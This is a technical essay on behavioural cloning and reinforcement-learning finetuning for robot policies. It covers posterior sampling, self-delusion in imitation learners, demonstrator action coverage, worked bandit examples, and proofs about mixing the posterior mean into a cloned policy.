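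Whether finetuning benefits more from keeping one draw or drawing again at every step depends on the algorithm. If success requires several unusual actions in a row, a kept draw is more likely to produce them together, as in the corridor. Best-of-N benefits from variety among its candidate actions in a single state. With 32 candidates, the number Wagenmaker and colleagues used in one set of simulations, the third action in the table's state would be among them with probability 0.94 if each came from a fresh draw. The probability would be 0.74 if all 32 came from one kept policy, because some sampled policies almost never take that action.

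### Counting one's own actions as evidence

A program can behave as if it had kept one draw without ever drawing a policy. Suppose it samples an action from the posterior mean, then adds that action to its data as if the demonstrator had taken it, and repeats. After t steps, its probability for the next action is

$$\frac{\int \pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\prod_{i\le t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,p(\pi\mid D)\,d\pi}{\int\prod_{i\le t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,p(\pi\mid D)\,d\pi}.$$

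Multiplying these fractions over an episode cancels each numerator with the next denominator, leaving the average of products given above for a kept draw. In the table's example, taking the third action raises its count from 0 to 1, so the posterior becomes Dirichlet(8, 2, 2, 1), which gives the 2/13. To match drawing a new policy for each episode, the program has to discard its own actions when an episode ends. If it never does, its behaviour matches a single draw kept forever, and its posterior keeps narrowing without new evidence about the demonstrator.

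The cancellation works because what happens after an action does not depend on which candidate policy is the true one. It fails when something the learner cannot see affects both the demonstrator's action and the outcome. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A learner trained on the expert's choices, but without the expert's knowledge, opens each box with probability 1/2. Because the opened box always held the prize in the recordings, a learner that treats its own choice as one of the expert's becomes certain of finding the prize in whichever box it picks, although the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

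They also tried it on a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If the learner counts its own pull as an expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 6. A pull without a payout should divide those odds by 3, but with the extra factor of 6 it doubles them. In two of three runs of twenty pulls each, this learner settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and got five payouts.

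The learner can correct this by treating its own action as an *intervention*, a choice made from outside the model. It then leaves the factor of 6 out of Bayes' rule and updates only on what happens next, so a payout multiplies the odds by 3 and a failure divides them by 3. In all three runs with this correction, the learner was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs are only an illustration, but these changes in the odds explain the result.

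Ortega and colleagues' corrected learner draws a new guess about the hidden information at every step, which makes it a form of Thompson sampling. The correction also allows a learner to keep one guess for a whole episode. The delusion comes from a learner treating its own actions as evidence, and it can stick to a guess without doing that. But it then ignores what it finds out along the way until the next draw, so it could keep opening the box with the frog.

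A cloned robot policy can have the same problem even if it sees only the current camera image, because the image shows where its earlier actions have moved the arm. Suppose there are two pots with lids, and the demonstrator knows which one is empty and reaches for it. In the recordings, an arm halfway to the left pot means that the left pot is empty. A robot whose arm drifts left by chance will then continue to the left pot, whether or not that pot is empty.

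Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* to train a network that avoids self-delusion. The learner predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction and continues from there. The expert, who knows the hidden information, then reveals the action they would have taken, and the loss penalises the learner for giving that action a low probability. This resembles DAgger, an earlier algorithm where an expert labels the states a learner reaches. But DAgger addresses errors in unfamiliar states, whereas self-delusion would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

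Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough for this method. If the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to a recording that starts with the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden information may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021. They expect little harm where observations reveal the hidden information, as they would if a camera could see into the pots.

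### Whether independent noise makes a robot dither

PostBC draws new noise each time it uses a recorded action in training, so the finished policy imitates an average over the posterior and does not keep one sampled policy from step to step. *TMRL* objects that such noise is typically uncorrelated across time steps and often makes the robot dither. Independent noise can indeed shake the arm a good deal without taking it anywhere new, because the errors partly cancel. If each movement has an independent random error of typical size σ, the arm is typically about 4σ off course after 16 movements, whereas a constant error of the same size would take it 16σ away.

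*TMRL* reports tests on two simulated tasks, navigating a maze and moving a cube, with goals outside the training data. After finetuning, PostBC did about as well as a policy from ordinary cloning, and both had almost no success with the cube. The paper attributes this partly to dithering, but the tests don't isolate its effect, because no run used the same amount of noise with errors correlated over time. PostBC also adds noise only at recorded states, so it may not have broadened the policy where these goals required it. *TMRL*'s own method varies the policy's input instead, so that the robot can use whole sequences of actions from similar situations.

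A partial reply is that many of Wagenmaker and colleagues' policies output *action chunks*, short sequences that the robot executes before running the policy again. They used chunks of four actions in all their tests on Libero, a set of simulated household tasks, and in some on Robomimic, another simulator. If all four actions in a chunk shared the same error, the arm would be about 8σ off course after 16 movements instead of 4σ.

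Chunks only help if the errors within them are correlated, though. For some Libero tests, Wagenmaker and colleagues estimated a full covariance matrix, which can represent these correlations. For the Best-of-N tests on Libero, they used a diagonal matrix, which makes all errors independent, even within a chunk. On the real robot arm and in the Best-of-N tests on Robomimic, each chunk was a single action. PostBC still improved more than ordinary cloning on the real arm, so independent noise did not prevent finetuning from working there. A direct test would compare two policies with equal amounts of noise, only one of which keeps its deviation fixed for a whole episode. Neither paper includes such a test in its main comparisons.

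## How maximum-likelihood cloning loses actions the demonstrator takes

Finetuning can learn only from actions that the robot takes, and maximum-likelihood cloning rules out some actions that the demonstrator takes. Losing these actions has little effect on the cloned policy's average reward, but it can prevent finetuning from improving the policy at all.

### Demonstrator action coverage

Write π^dem for the demonstrator's policy, with a separate list of action probabilities for each step h of the episode. Wagenmaker and colleagues define *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter γ > 0 as the condition

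$$\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi^{\text{dem}}_h(a\mid s)\qquad\text{for every state } s,\text{ step } h\text{ and action } a.$$

An action with probability p takes an average of 1/p independent draws to appear once. If a policy gives every action at least γ times the demonstrator's probability, it therefore needs at most 1/γ times as many draws on average to produce any action the demonstrator takes. For example, if γ = 0.1 and the demonstrator takes an action 5% of the time, the policy needs at most 200 draws on average, compared with the demonstrator's 20. Summing the probabilities over all actions shows that γ can be at most 1, and only the demonstrator's own policy reaches γ = 1.

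The worst-covered action in the worst-covered state determines γ for the whole policy, so γ is zero if the policy gives no probability to even one action the demonstrator takes. For the cloned policy, this means that the first recording in a state can reduce coverage. In a state without recordings, the cloned policy by convention gives each of the A actions probability 1/A, which is at least 1/A times the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. After one recording, it puts all its probability on the recorded action. If the demonstrator sometimes takes a different action there, coverage in that state drops from at least 1/A to zero.

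Good coverage does not guarantee that finetuning will succeed. A uniformly random policy has coverage of at least 1/A everywhere but may still never complete the task. If success takes ten unusual actions in a row, each covered with γ = 0.1, the sequence can be ten billion times rarer than under the demonstrator. Coverage can also change during finetuning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that Best-of-N always samples from the original policy, while policy optimisation samples from a policy that keeps changing, so it is unclear whether the initial coverage lasts.

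### Why average reward does not register the loss

By the standard of average reward, cloning is hard to beat. Let J(π) be a policy's expected total reward per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analysed the cloned policy n(s,a)/n(s), with uniformly random actions in unvisited states. They proved that

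$$J(\pi^{\text{dem}})-\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\hat\pi)\bigr]\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^2S\log T}{T},$$

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor and the expectation averages over the datasets that the demonstrator might have produced. They also proved that for every learning method there is some task and demonstrator for which the shortfall is at least of order H²S/T, or of order H if that is smaller. Without reward information, then, no method has a worst-case guarantee that improves on cloning's by more than the logarithm.

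The bound is easiest to derive for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. The cloned policy can then go wrong only in a state that no demonstration reached at that step. If the demonstrator reaches a state with probability w, the chance that all T demonstrations miss it and a new episode reaches it is w(1 − w)^T, which is at most about 1/(eT). Over S states this adds up to at most order S/T. The first mistake can come at any of H steps and can lose up to H in reward, so the expected loss is at most order H²S/T. The lower bound also relies on unvisited states, where the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads. It holds even if the learner can query the demonstrator during T episodes of its own, as in DAgger.

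Rajaraman and colleagues show that the cloned policy's expected shortfall comes only from episodes that reach a state without recordings, even when the demonstrator acts at random. In any one dataset, the observed action frequencies differ from the demonstrator's probabilities by an error that shrinks slowly, at order √(A/T), even with a single state. But averaged over datasets, the observed frequency of an action in a visited state equals the demonstrator's probability. They extend this argument rigorously to whole episodes with a *coupling*, which pairs the cloned policy's random choices with the demonstrator's.

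The same averaging hides lost actions. Suppose the only rewarded action is one that the demonstrator takes 2% of the time, and there are five recordings. In 90% of datasets the action is missing, and the cloned policy never takes it. In most of the others it appears once, and the cloned policy takes it 20% of the time. Averaged over all datasets, the cloned policy takes the action exactly 2% of the time, so the expected shortfall is zero. But a robot is trained on only one dataset, so it has a 90% chance of never taking the rewarded action.

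The bound is also uninformative for small robot datasets. With ten demonstrations of a hundred steps each, H²S/T is 1,000 times the number of states, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. At that scale, cloning is near-optimal only in the sense that no other method has a useful worst-case guarantee either.

### A bandit with two rare arms

Wagenmaker and colleagues show in Proposition 2 how much a lost action can matter. Their example is a bandit with three arms and one pull per episode. The first arm never gives a reward. Exactly one of the other two gives a reward of 1 every time, but the learner does not know which. The demonstrator pulls the arms with probabilities 1 − 4ε, 2ε and 2ε. With ε = 0.01, these are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the demonstrator's average reward is 0.02 per episode, while the best policy's is 1.

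The chance that neither rare arm appears in T demonstrations is 0.96^T, and the chance that the paying arm is missing is 0.98^T:

| Demonstrations | Both rare arms missing | Paying arm missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

If both rare arms are missing, the cloned policy always pulls the first arm and earns nothing. When T is below 1/(20ε), which is 5 here, the proposition guarantees at least a one-half probability of losing more than ε relative to the demonstrator. By exact calculation, this probability stays above one half up to T = 16.

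Finetuning the cloned policy on its own rollouts does not help. Each rollout consists of one pull of the first arm and a reward of 0, whichever rare arm gives the reward. Any finetuning algorithm that relies on these rollouts must therefore behave the same way in both cases. Suppose it learns to pull the third arm with probability q. Its expected reward is q if the third arm gives the reward and at most 1 − q if the second arm does, so in one of the two cases it is no more than 1/2. Choosing between the rare arms by a coin toss already guarantees 1/2 in both cases, and no number of rollouts of the cloned policy can improve on that guarantee.

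This argument requires a bandit with two rare arms. If one of them appears in the recordings, the cloned policy will sometimes pull it, and a learner given the information that exactly one rare arm yields a reward can work out which one. Best-of-N doesn't use this information and fails whenever the rewarding arm is missing from the recordings, so the last column is the relevant one.

The demonstrator in this example is unusually bad, choosing a worthless arm 96% of the time. Losing a rare alternative does much less harm when the common action is the good one. The example also depends on the missing arms having probability exactly zero during finetuning, and on the finetuning algorithm never exploring on its own. An algorithm that pulled arms uniformly at random would find the rewarding one in three pulls on average.

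A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have the same effect. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) by rewarding language models for producing a particular film quotation. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some copies to produce the quotation more often and others to avoid it. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, the copies trained to produce it learned quickly, and the copies trained to avoid it never learned. An unmodified model that started with a probability of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 training steps and then succeeded, while a smaller unmodified model that started at about 0.5% failed.

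But Clay and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could teach the quotation to models that had almost no chance of producing it at first, if the reward gave partial credit for text that resembled it. Each update made slightly closer attempts more likely, so the model could approach the quotation gradually. The reward in the corn task gives no partial credit.

### What uniform noise costs

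The obvious repair is to take a random action now and then:

$$\hat\pi^{\alpha}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\alpha}{A}.$$

Every action now has probability at least α/A. In the bandit, setting α = 0.1 makes the policy pull each missing arm once in 30 pulls on average. This loses no reward, because the first arm gives none. Random actions do more harm in other tasks, because the policy takes them just as often in states with a thousand recordings as in states with one.

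Proposition 3 of Wagenmaker and colleagues combines both kinds of state in one task with two actions. Half of the episodes are like carrying the corn across the table, because using the second action even once forfeits the reward. The demonstrator always takes the first action in these episodes and earns a reward of 1 at the end. The other half start in one of many side states, with probabilities of roughly 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and only the first step affects the reward. The first action earns 1, the second earns 1 − 4ε, and the demonstrator takes each half the time. The demonstrator's average reward across all episodes is therefore 1 − ε.

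The carrying episodes limit the amount of noise. At each step the noisy policy slips with probability α/2. Suppose its average reward may fall short of the demonstrator's by at most ε. Even if it chose perfectly in every side state, which would gain it ε, it could lose at most 2ε from dropped corn. So

$$\tfrac12\Bigl[1-(1-\alpha/2)^{H-1}\Bigr]\le 2\epsilon .$$

This implies α ≤ 16ε/(H − 1), which the proposition relaxes to α ≤ 32ε. For ε = 0.01 and a hundred steps, solving the inequality exactly gives a maximum α of about 0.0008.

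The side states show how little coverage this provides. Whatever the number of demonstrations, some side state has a starting probability between 1/(2T) and 1/T. With probability at least 1/(4e), or about 9%, exactly one demonstration starts there and the demonstrator takes the second action. The cloned policy then gives the first action probability 0, although the demonstrator takes it with probability 1/2. Noise raises the 0 to α/2, so γ cannot exceed α. With α = 0.0008, finding the first action takes about 1,200 times as many draws from the noisy policy as from the demonstrator.

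More demonstrations make this worse if the noisy policy has to keep cloning's guarantee on average reward. The permitted loss ε is then of order H²S log T / T, so α and γ have to shrink at the same rate, roughly as 1/T. Meanwhile, the task still has a side state that the demonstrations visit about once. (The construction needs more side states as T grows, but only about one more each time T doubles.)

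The proposition states the limit as γ ≤ 64ε/A. Since the construction has only two actions, it proves only γ ≤ 32ε and does not show how coverage depends on A, although spreading the noise over more actions leaves less for each. The constants are also so large that, even for a two-step task, 32ε falls below 1 only from about 25,000 demonstrations, if ε is exactly H²S log T / T. The result is therefore much more informative about how fast coverage shrinks than about its value for a dataset of ordinary size.

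Wagenmaker and colleagues also claim that without any noise, no policy restricted to the cloned policy's actions could match the demonstrator on this task. Their proof shows only that such a policy falls short of the *best* policy by at least 2ε/T. It could still outperform the demonstrator by always taking the first action in the common side states. The bandit is the better example of a cloned policy that finetuning cannot make as good as the demonstrator.

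With uniform noise, the carrying episodes and the rare side states have to share one value of α. Mixing in the posterior mean policy avoids this problem because it adds variety mainly in states with few recordings.

### When maximum likelihood does cover the data

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, reach a more favourable conclusion about maximum likelihood. They study language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of recorded text. This is behavioural cloning with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. For a prompt x and a complete response y, they define the *coverage profile* of a model π̂ as

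$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi^{\text{dem}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi^{\text{dem}}(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where π^dem is now the source of the training text. It is the share of the demonstrator's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so smaller is better. It also determines how much sampling Best-of-N needs. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, state the result as follows: if Cov_N is at most 1/2, then 2N log(1/η) samples are enough to bring the expected reward within Cov_N + η of the demonstrator's. For N = 10 and η = 0.01, that is about 92 samples. The result assumes that Best-of-N can see the true reward of each sample, whereas a robot has to rely on a learned value function.

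The usual measure of fit is *cross-entropy*, the average of −log π̂(y | x) over the demonstrator's responses. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something the demonstrator does. It can also grow with the length of the response even when the model is good, because small errors at each token add up. The coverage profile instead counts each badly covered response once, however poor the coverage.

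Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood makes this count small. Each recorded response that the model makes N times too rare lowers its log-likelihood by at least log N relative to the true policy's. But if the true policy is among the candidates, the maximum-likelihood model's total log-likelihood is at least as high as the true policy's. The model can make up only a limited amount of this loss on the other recordings, so there cannot be many such responses. The resulting bound on Cov_N shrinks as the number of recordings grows. One part of the bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/log N as N increases. The other part comes from responses missing from the recordings, and increasing N reduces it much less.

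In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the excess cross-entropy at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the response, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. Coverage could still get worse during training even as cross-entropy improved. Malladi and colleagues found a similar conflict in a related task. Standard training reached the lowest cross-entropy, but models that were no longer trained on examples they already fitted were more likely to find the rewarded path within eight tries.

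These results are consistent with the bandit example. When both rare arms are missing, γ is 0 and the cross-entropy is infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.04 for every N, because the model covers the arm that the demonstrator pulls 96% of the time. The missing 4% includes the only arm that gives a reward. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that good responses are reasonably common in the data. In their example, the demonstrator is right 10% of the time, so a coverage failure of 0.01 lowers the reward by at most 0.1. In the bandit, the demonstrator is right 2% of the time, so the same calculation with a coverage failure of 0.04 bounds the loss only at 2, which guarantees nothing because the maximum reward is 1.

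More data resolves this conflict in the bandit, which has a single state, because two hundred demonstrations will almost certainly include the rewarded arm. In the task with side states, the two measures conflict at any sample size. When the first action is missing in a side state with a starting probability of at most 1/T, that state adds at most 1/(2T) to the coverage profile, an amount that vanishes as the data grow. But that one missing action makes γ zero, and this happens in some side state in at least 9% of datasets, however large.

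A high γ does not guarantee a good coverage profile either. If a policy makes each of 20 actions half as likely as the demonstrator does, it has γ = 0.5 at every step, but it is about a million times less likely than the demonstrator to produce the whole sequence.

Which measure is more useful depends on which situations arise during finetuning. Chen and colleagues assume the same distribution of prompts before and after finetuning, so a situation that was rare in the recordings stays rare and matters little. But a robot may have to practise from positions that the demonstrator seldom visited, or end up in them through its own mistakes, and an action missing there can matter in many episodes.

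Wagenmaker and colleagues regard the two sets of results as complementary, with cloning's failures most serious when the dataset is small. They also note that rescaling the gradient at each training step, one of the remedies Chen and colleagues propose, would not solve the problem here. Rescaling keeps long responses from slowing down or destabilising training, but the policy that best fits the bandit's recordings still gives probability zero to the arms missing from them.

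## What adding the posterior guarantees

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that mixing a little of the posterior mean policy into the cloned policy restores the missing actions, and that the mixture's loss of reward is of the same order as the cloned policy's.

### The mixture in Theorem 1

With π̂ as the cloned policy and λ pretend observations spread evenly over the A actions, the mixture is

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\frac{n(s,a)+\lambda/A}{n(s)+\lambda},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\max\{A,\,H,\,\log(HT)\}},$$

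where λ is again the larger of A and 4 log(HT). With four actions, a hundred steps and ten demonstrations, the posterior mean gets a weight of only 0.01.

Theorem 1 bounds the mixture's expected shortfall from the demonstrator at order H²S log T/T, the same as cloning's. It also guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the demonstrations, every action in every state at every step satisfies

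$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{1}{A+H+\log(HT)}\,\min\left\{\frac{\pi^{\text{dem}}(a\mid s)}{\log(SH/\delta)},\;\frac{1}{A+\log(HT)}\right\}.$$

If the demonstrator takes an action less often than about 1/A, the first term in the braces is smaller. Ignoring logarithms, the mixture's probability of taking that action is then at least 1/(A + H) times the demonstrator's, so producing the action takes at most about A + H times as many draws from the mixture as from the demonstrator.

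For more common actions, the second term acts as a cap. Suppose there are ten actions and a hundred steps, and a state was recorded only once. The mixture gives an action missing from that recording a probability of about 0.001, whether the demonstrator takes it 10% of the time or 50%. The ratio of the mixture's probability to the demonstrator's is about 0.01 in the first case but only 0.002 in the second. Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that, for common actions, the mixture needs up to A(A + H) times as many draws as the demonstrator.

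### The bandit again

If 16 demonstrations in the three-armed bandit show only the common arm, the cloned policy never pulls either rare arm, one of which gives a reward.

The add-one posterior mean gives each rare arm a probability of 1/19, or about 0.053. Here A = 3, H = 1 and log 16 is about 2.8, so the mixing weight is 1/3. The proof uses λ = 4 log 16, or about 11.1 pretend observations, which gives each rare arm more probability than the add-one rule.

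| Policy, if all 16 recorded pulls were of the common arm | Probability of each rare arm | Average pulls until the paying arm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.02 | 50 |
| Cloned policy | 0 | never |
| Add-one posterior mean alone | 0.053 | 19 |
| Cloning mixed with the add-one mean | 0.018 | 57 |
| Cloning mixed with the mean used in the proof | 0.045 | 22 |

With either mixture, finetuning can work because the outcomes of its attempts now depend on which arm gives the reward. Once a value function has identified that arm, Best-of-N with 32 candidates will include it 43% of the time with the add-one mixture and 77% of the time with the mixture in the proof. The average rewards are therefore 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 for the demonstrator. An algorithm that changes the policy itself could get close to 1.

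### Why the missing actions come back

The coverage half of the proof depends on the expected number of recordings of an action. If the demonstrator takes an action in a given state with probability p, then n visits to that state should contain about np recordings of that action.

When np is large, the observed frequency in the recordings is a good estimate of p. For p = 0.05 and a thousand visits, the expected count is 50, and the chance of seeing fewer than 25 is below 1 in 500. So the observed frequency is almost certainly at least p/2. The pretend observations only pull the estimate towards 1/A, so the posterior mean is then at least the smaller of p/2 and 1/A.

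When np is small, the recordings may not contain the action. An action with probability p is missing from all n visits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so unless the data had less than a 5% chance of occurring, a missing action has p of at most about 3/n. The add-one rule gives it probability 1/(n + A), which is roughly a third of that bound when n is much larger than A. When n is smaller than A, the rule gives it at least 1/(2A), which is where the cap comes from.

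The 3 in this calculation is log 20. The theorem contains log(SH/δ) because a stricter guarantee has to cover unluckier datasets, and one that holds in all states and steps at once has to cover bad luck in any of them. For example, in the bandit with 200 demonstrations, the rewarded arm is missing from only 2% of datasets. In those, the mixture in the proof gives that arm a probability of 0.006, which is 30% of the demonstrator's.

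Chen and colleagues divide the problem in the same way for a coin that seldom lands heads. If the expected number of heads is at least several, maximum likelihood estimates the probability of heads to within a factor of two. Otherwise, they ignore heads, since missing it barely affects their average measure of coverage. Theorem 1 applies to every action, so rare actions can't be ignored, and the pretend observations cover them.

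### Why performance survives

Since the posterior mean is a weighted average of the cloned policy and the uniformly random one, the mixture becomes

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=\bigl(1-\rho(s)\bigr)\,\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\rho(s)}{A},\qquad \rho(s)=\frac{\alpha\lambda}{n(s)+\lambda}.$$

So the mixture is still cloning with random actions added, but the rate of random actions, ρ(s), now depends on the state and falls as recordings of that state accumulate.

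One random action can cost at most the whole reward of an episode, which is H. It remains to count the random actions. If the demonstrator reaches a state at a given step with probability w, the recordings should contain about wT visits to it. The chance that an episode reaches the state and the policy then acts at random is about

$$w\cdot\frac{\alpha\lambda}{wT+\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\lambda}{T}.$$

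This limit is the same for every state, because the policy rarely acts at random in common states and episodes rarely reach rare ones. Over S states and H steps, the expected number of random actions is at most αλHS/T, and they reduce the expected return by at most αλH²S/T. The choice of α keeps αλ at 4 or less, so this reduction is at most the same order as cloning's own shortfall.

One of the two gaps in this sketch is that a state may receive far fewer visits than expected, which would make the policy act at random there too often. Wagenmaker and colleagues deal with this by making λ at least 4 log(HT). With that many pretend observations, n(s) + λ is at least half of wT + λ in every state at once, except in a fraction S/T of datasets.

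The other gap is that the robot follows the cloned policy, which may reach rarely recorded states more often than the demonstrator does. To bound this effect, the proof treats λ/(wT + λ) as a reward and compares how much of it the two policies collect. Rajaraman and colleagues had bounded how far the cloned policy's reward can fall below the demonstrator's. This proof needs a bound on how far it can rise above the demonstrator's, so Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a reversed version of one of the lemmas. (Applying the original bound to one minus this reward would give the same result.) The excess is at most of order H²S log T/T, and each extra random action may again reduce the total reward by H. A weight α of at most 1/H cancels this last factor of H.

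The task on which uniform noise failed shows the benefit of a separate noise rate for each state. Here, its carrying episodes last a hundred steps, and one wrong action during them forfeits the reward. Some of the task's side states have only one recording.

| Demonstrations | Random-action rate while carrying | Random-action rate in a side state with one recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0098 |
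| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0098 |

When a side state's only recording does not include one of its two actions, the rate in the last column is also the coverage of the missing action. Uniform noise that dropped the corn equally often would have to use the rate in the middle column everywhere, so its coverage would be about 12 times lower with a thousand demonstrations and more than 700 times lower with a hundred thousand.

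At each step, the mixture also keeps at least 1 − α of the cloned policy's probability for any action. Since α is at most 1/H, any complete sequence of actions keeps at least a quarter of the probability it had under the cloned policy. Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile over whole responses, so the mixture's profile at 4N is no worse than the cloned policy's at N.

### How much coverage any method can have

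Theorem 2 proves an upper limit on every method that matches cloning's performance guarantee. Its example is a bandit with A arms, where the first arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. One possible demonstrator always pulls the first arm. The other A − 1 possible demonstrators each pull a different zero-reward arm with probability 1/(2T) and the first arm otherwise.

About 60% of the time, T demonstrations from one of these other demonstrators contain no pull of the favourite arm. The learner then sees only pulls of the first arm and cannot tell which of the A demonstrators produced them. To have coverage γ for every possible demonstrator, it must give each worthless arm a probability of at least γ/(2T). If the demonstrator was in fact the one who always pulls the first arm, the learner loses at least (A − 1)γ/(2T) in reward. Cloning's guarantee allows a loss of order log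 T/T, so γ can be at most of order log T/A.

This ceiling matters mainly when there are many actions. With three arms, (log T)/A is already above 1 at 21 demonstrations, so the ceiling rules nothing out. The example also has only one state, so a separate rate for each state brings no benefit, and uniform noise at a rate of order (log T)/T would reach the same ceiling. The posterior has an advantage only in tasks where some states have many more recordings than others.

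Wagenmaker and colleagues say their coverage can hardly be improved when H is no larger than A. This is true for rare actions, because 1/(A + H) and 1/A then have the same order. For common actions, the cap leaves a further gap of up to a factor of A. At least in one-step tasks, this gap comes from the choice of α and λ. With α = 1 and 4 log T pretend observations in total, the same argument shows that every action gets coverage of order 1/A, up to logarithmic factors, while the lost reward stays of the same order.

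Theorem 2 covers only one-step episodes, so it does not show whether coverage has to fall as the episode length H grows. The 1/H in the mixing weight may be unnecessary. The cloned policy's extra visits to states with few recordings happen in episodes that have already reached a state with none. The bound for cloning already counts those episodes as complete losses, but the proof counts the loss from random actions in them again. A more careful count could probably allow a larger weight.

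### How far the guarantees reach

Theorem 1 holds for any fixed demonstrator, whether or not it came from the prior. This makes it stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over a prior, but it also means that the proof doesn't rely on the Bayesian interpretation. Adding λ/A to every count and mixing the result with cloning gives the same guarantee without any reference to a posterior.

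Adding λ/A to each count makes the policy the posterior mean under a Dirichlet(λ/A, …, λ/A) prior. When A is at least 4 log(HT), λ/A is 1, which gives the add-one rule and the uniform prior named in the theorem. Otherwise, the prior is more concentrated than the uniform one around policies that choose all actions about equally often. In the bandit with 16 demonstrations, each parameter is 3.7 instead of 1.

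The guarantee applies to the average policy, and a single posterior sample can have much worse coverage. After 16 pulls of the common arm, the sampled probability of a given rare arm follows a Beta(1, 18) distribution and falls below 0.002, a tenth of the demonstrator's value, in about 3.5% of samples. A policy for many states contains many such draws, and coverage depends on the worst of them. Across a thousand states with this same posterior, the smallest sampled probability of that arm averages about 0.00006. A robot that kept one sample for all its finetuning could therefore almost never try some actions. If it drew a new sample for each episode, it would try them again over time.

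In the abstract on the ICML page, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe the mixture's performance as "no worse" than the cloned policy's. They prove only that both satisfy a bound of the same order, so their performance could still differ greatly on a small dataset. With ten demonstrations of a hundred steps and four actions, the mixture acts at random with probability 0.0097 in a state with one recording and 0.0073 in a state with ten, which is hardly different from adding uniform noise to the cloned policy. If all ten demonstrations followed the same route, and one departure from it would ruin the attempt, the cloned policy would always succeed, while the mixture would fail about 42% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for a dataset of this size the bound is far larger than the total reward.

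The theorem also applies only to finite tables of states and actions, and it becomes weaker as A grows. For the robot arm with ten million possible movements, the mixing weight would be at most one in ten million. With camera images, the counts are not useful because the same image almost never appears twice. A neural network has to generalise from similar images instead, and the proof does not cover how it does so.

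Some evidence suggests that networks trained on images also overcommit where data are scarce. Sun and colleagues found that, late in training, diffusion policies became worse at removing small amounts of noise from held-out demonstrators' actions, even as they fitted their training data better. The error rose proportionally more for observations with few similar training examples. That supports adding more variety in such places, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to them.

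Finetuning may be slow even where the guarantee holds. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that coverage gives no general guarantee about how many attempts finetuning needs, and they leave open the problem of finding a condition that does.

They also claim only that coverage is necessary in some cases, whereas *TMRL* calls it a strict prerequisite for successful RL finetuning. *TMRL*'s claim is too strong, because independent exploration or partial credit can make up for poor coverage.

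In practice, too, more breadth does not always make finetuning faster, at least if breadth means success within many tries, which is different from action coverage. In some of Sun and colleagues' simulated tasks, a much earlier snapshot with more breadth but lower average success overtook the one they had selected, but only with a large enough finetuning budget.

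## Approximating posterior samples with neural networks

Counting doesn't work for continuous movements, but the posterior still has a short, exact formula when the actions in a single state follow a bell curve. This formula also leads to a way of drawing posterior samples by ordinary training, and the same method gives approximate samples for neural networks.

### One state with bell-curve actions

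Suppose the action is one number, such as the sideways speed of the gripper. In a given state the demonstrator draws it from a bell curve with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The prior on μ is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. After n recorded actions a₁, …, a_n, Bayes' rule gives a posterior density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\mu^2}{2}\Bigr)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(a_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

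The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another bell curve. The coefficient of −μ²/2 is 1 + n/σ², and the variance is its reciprocal:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sigma^2+n},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n}.$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as σ² extra recordings of the action 0. For σ = 0.2, this is 0.04 of a recording, and the posterior standard deviation of μ falls from 1 with no data to 0.196 after one recorded action and 0.0995 after four.

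Each posterior sample of μ gives one candidate policy, a normal distribution centred on that sample with variance σ². Averaging the candidates gives the posterior mean policy, whose variance is σ² plus the posterior variance of μ. Its standard deviation is 0.28 after one recording and 0.22 after four, and it approaches the demonstrator's 0.2 as the number of recordings grows.

### Drawing samples by refitting

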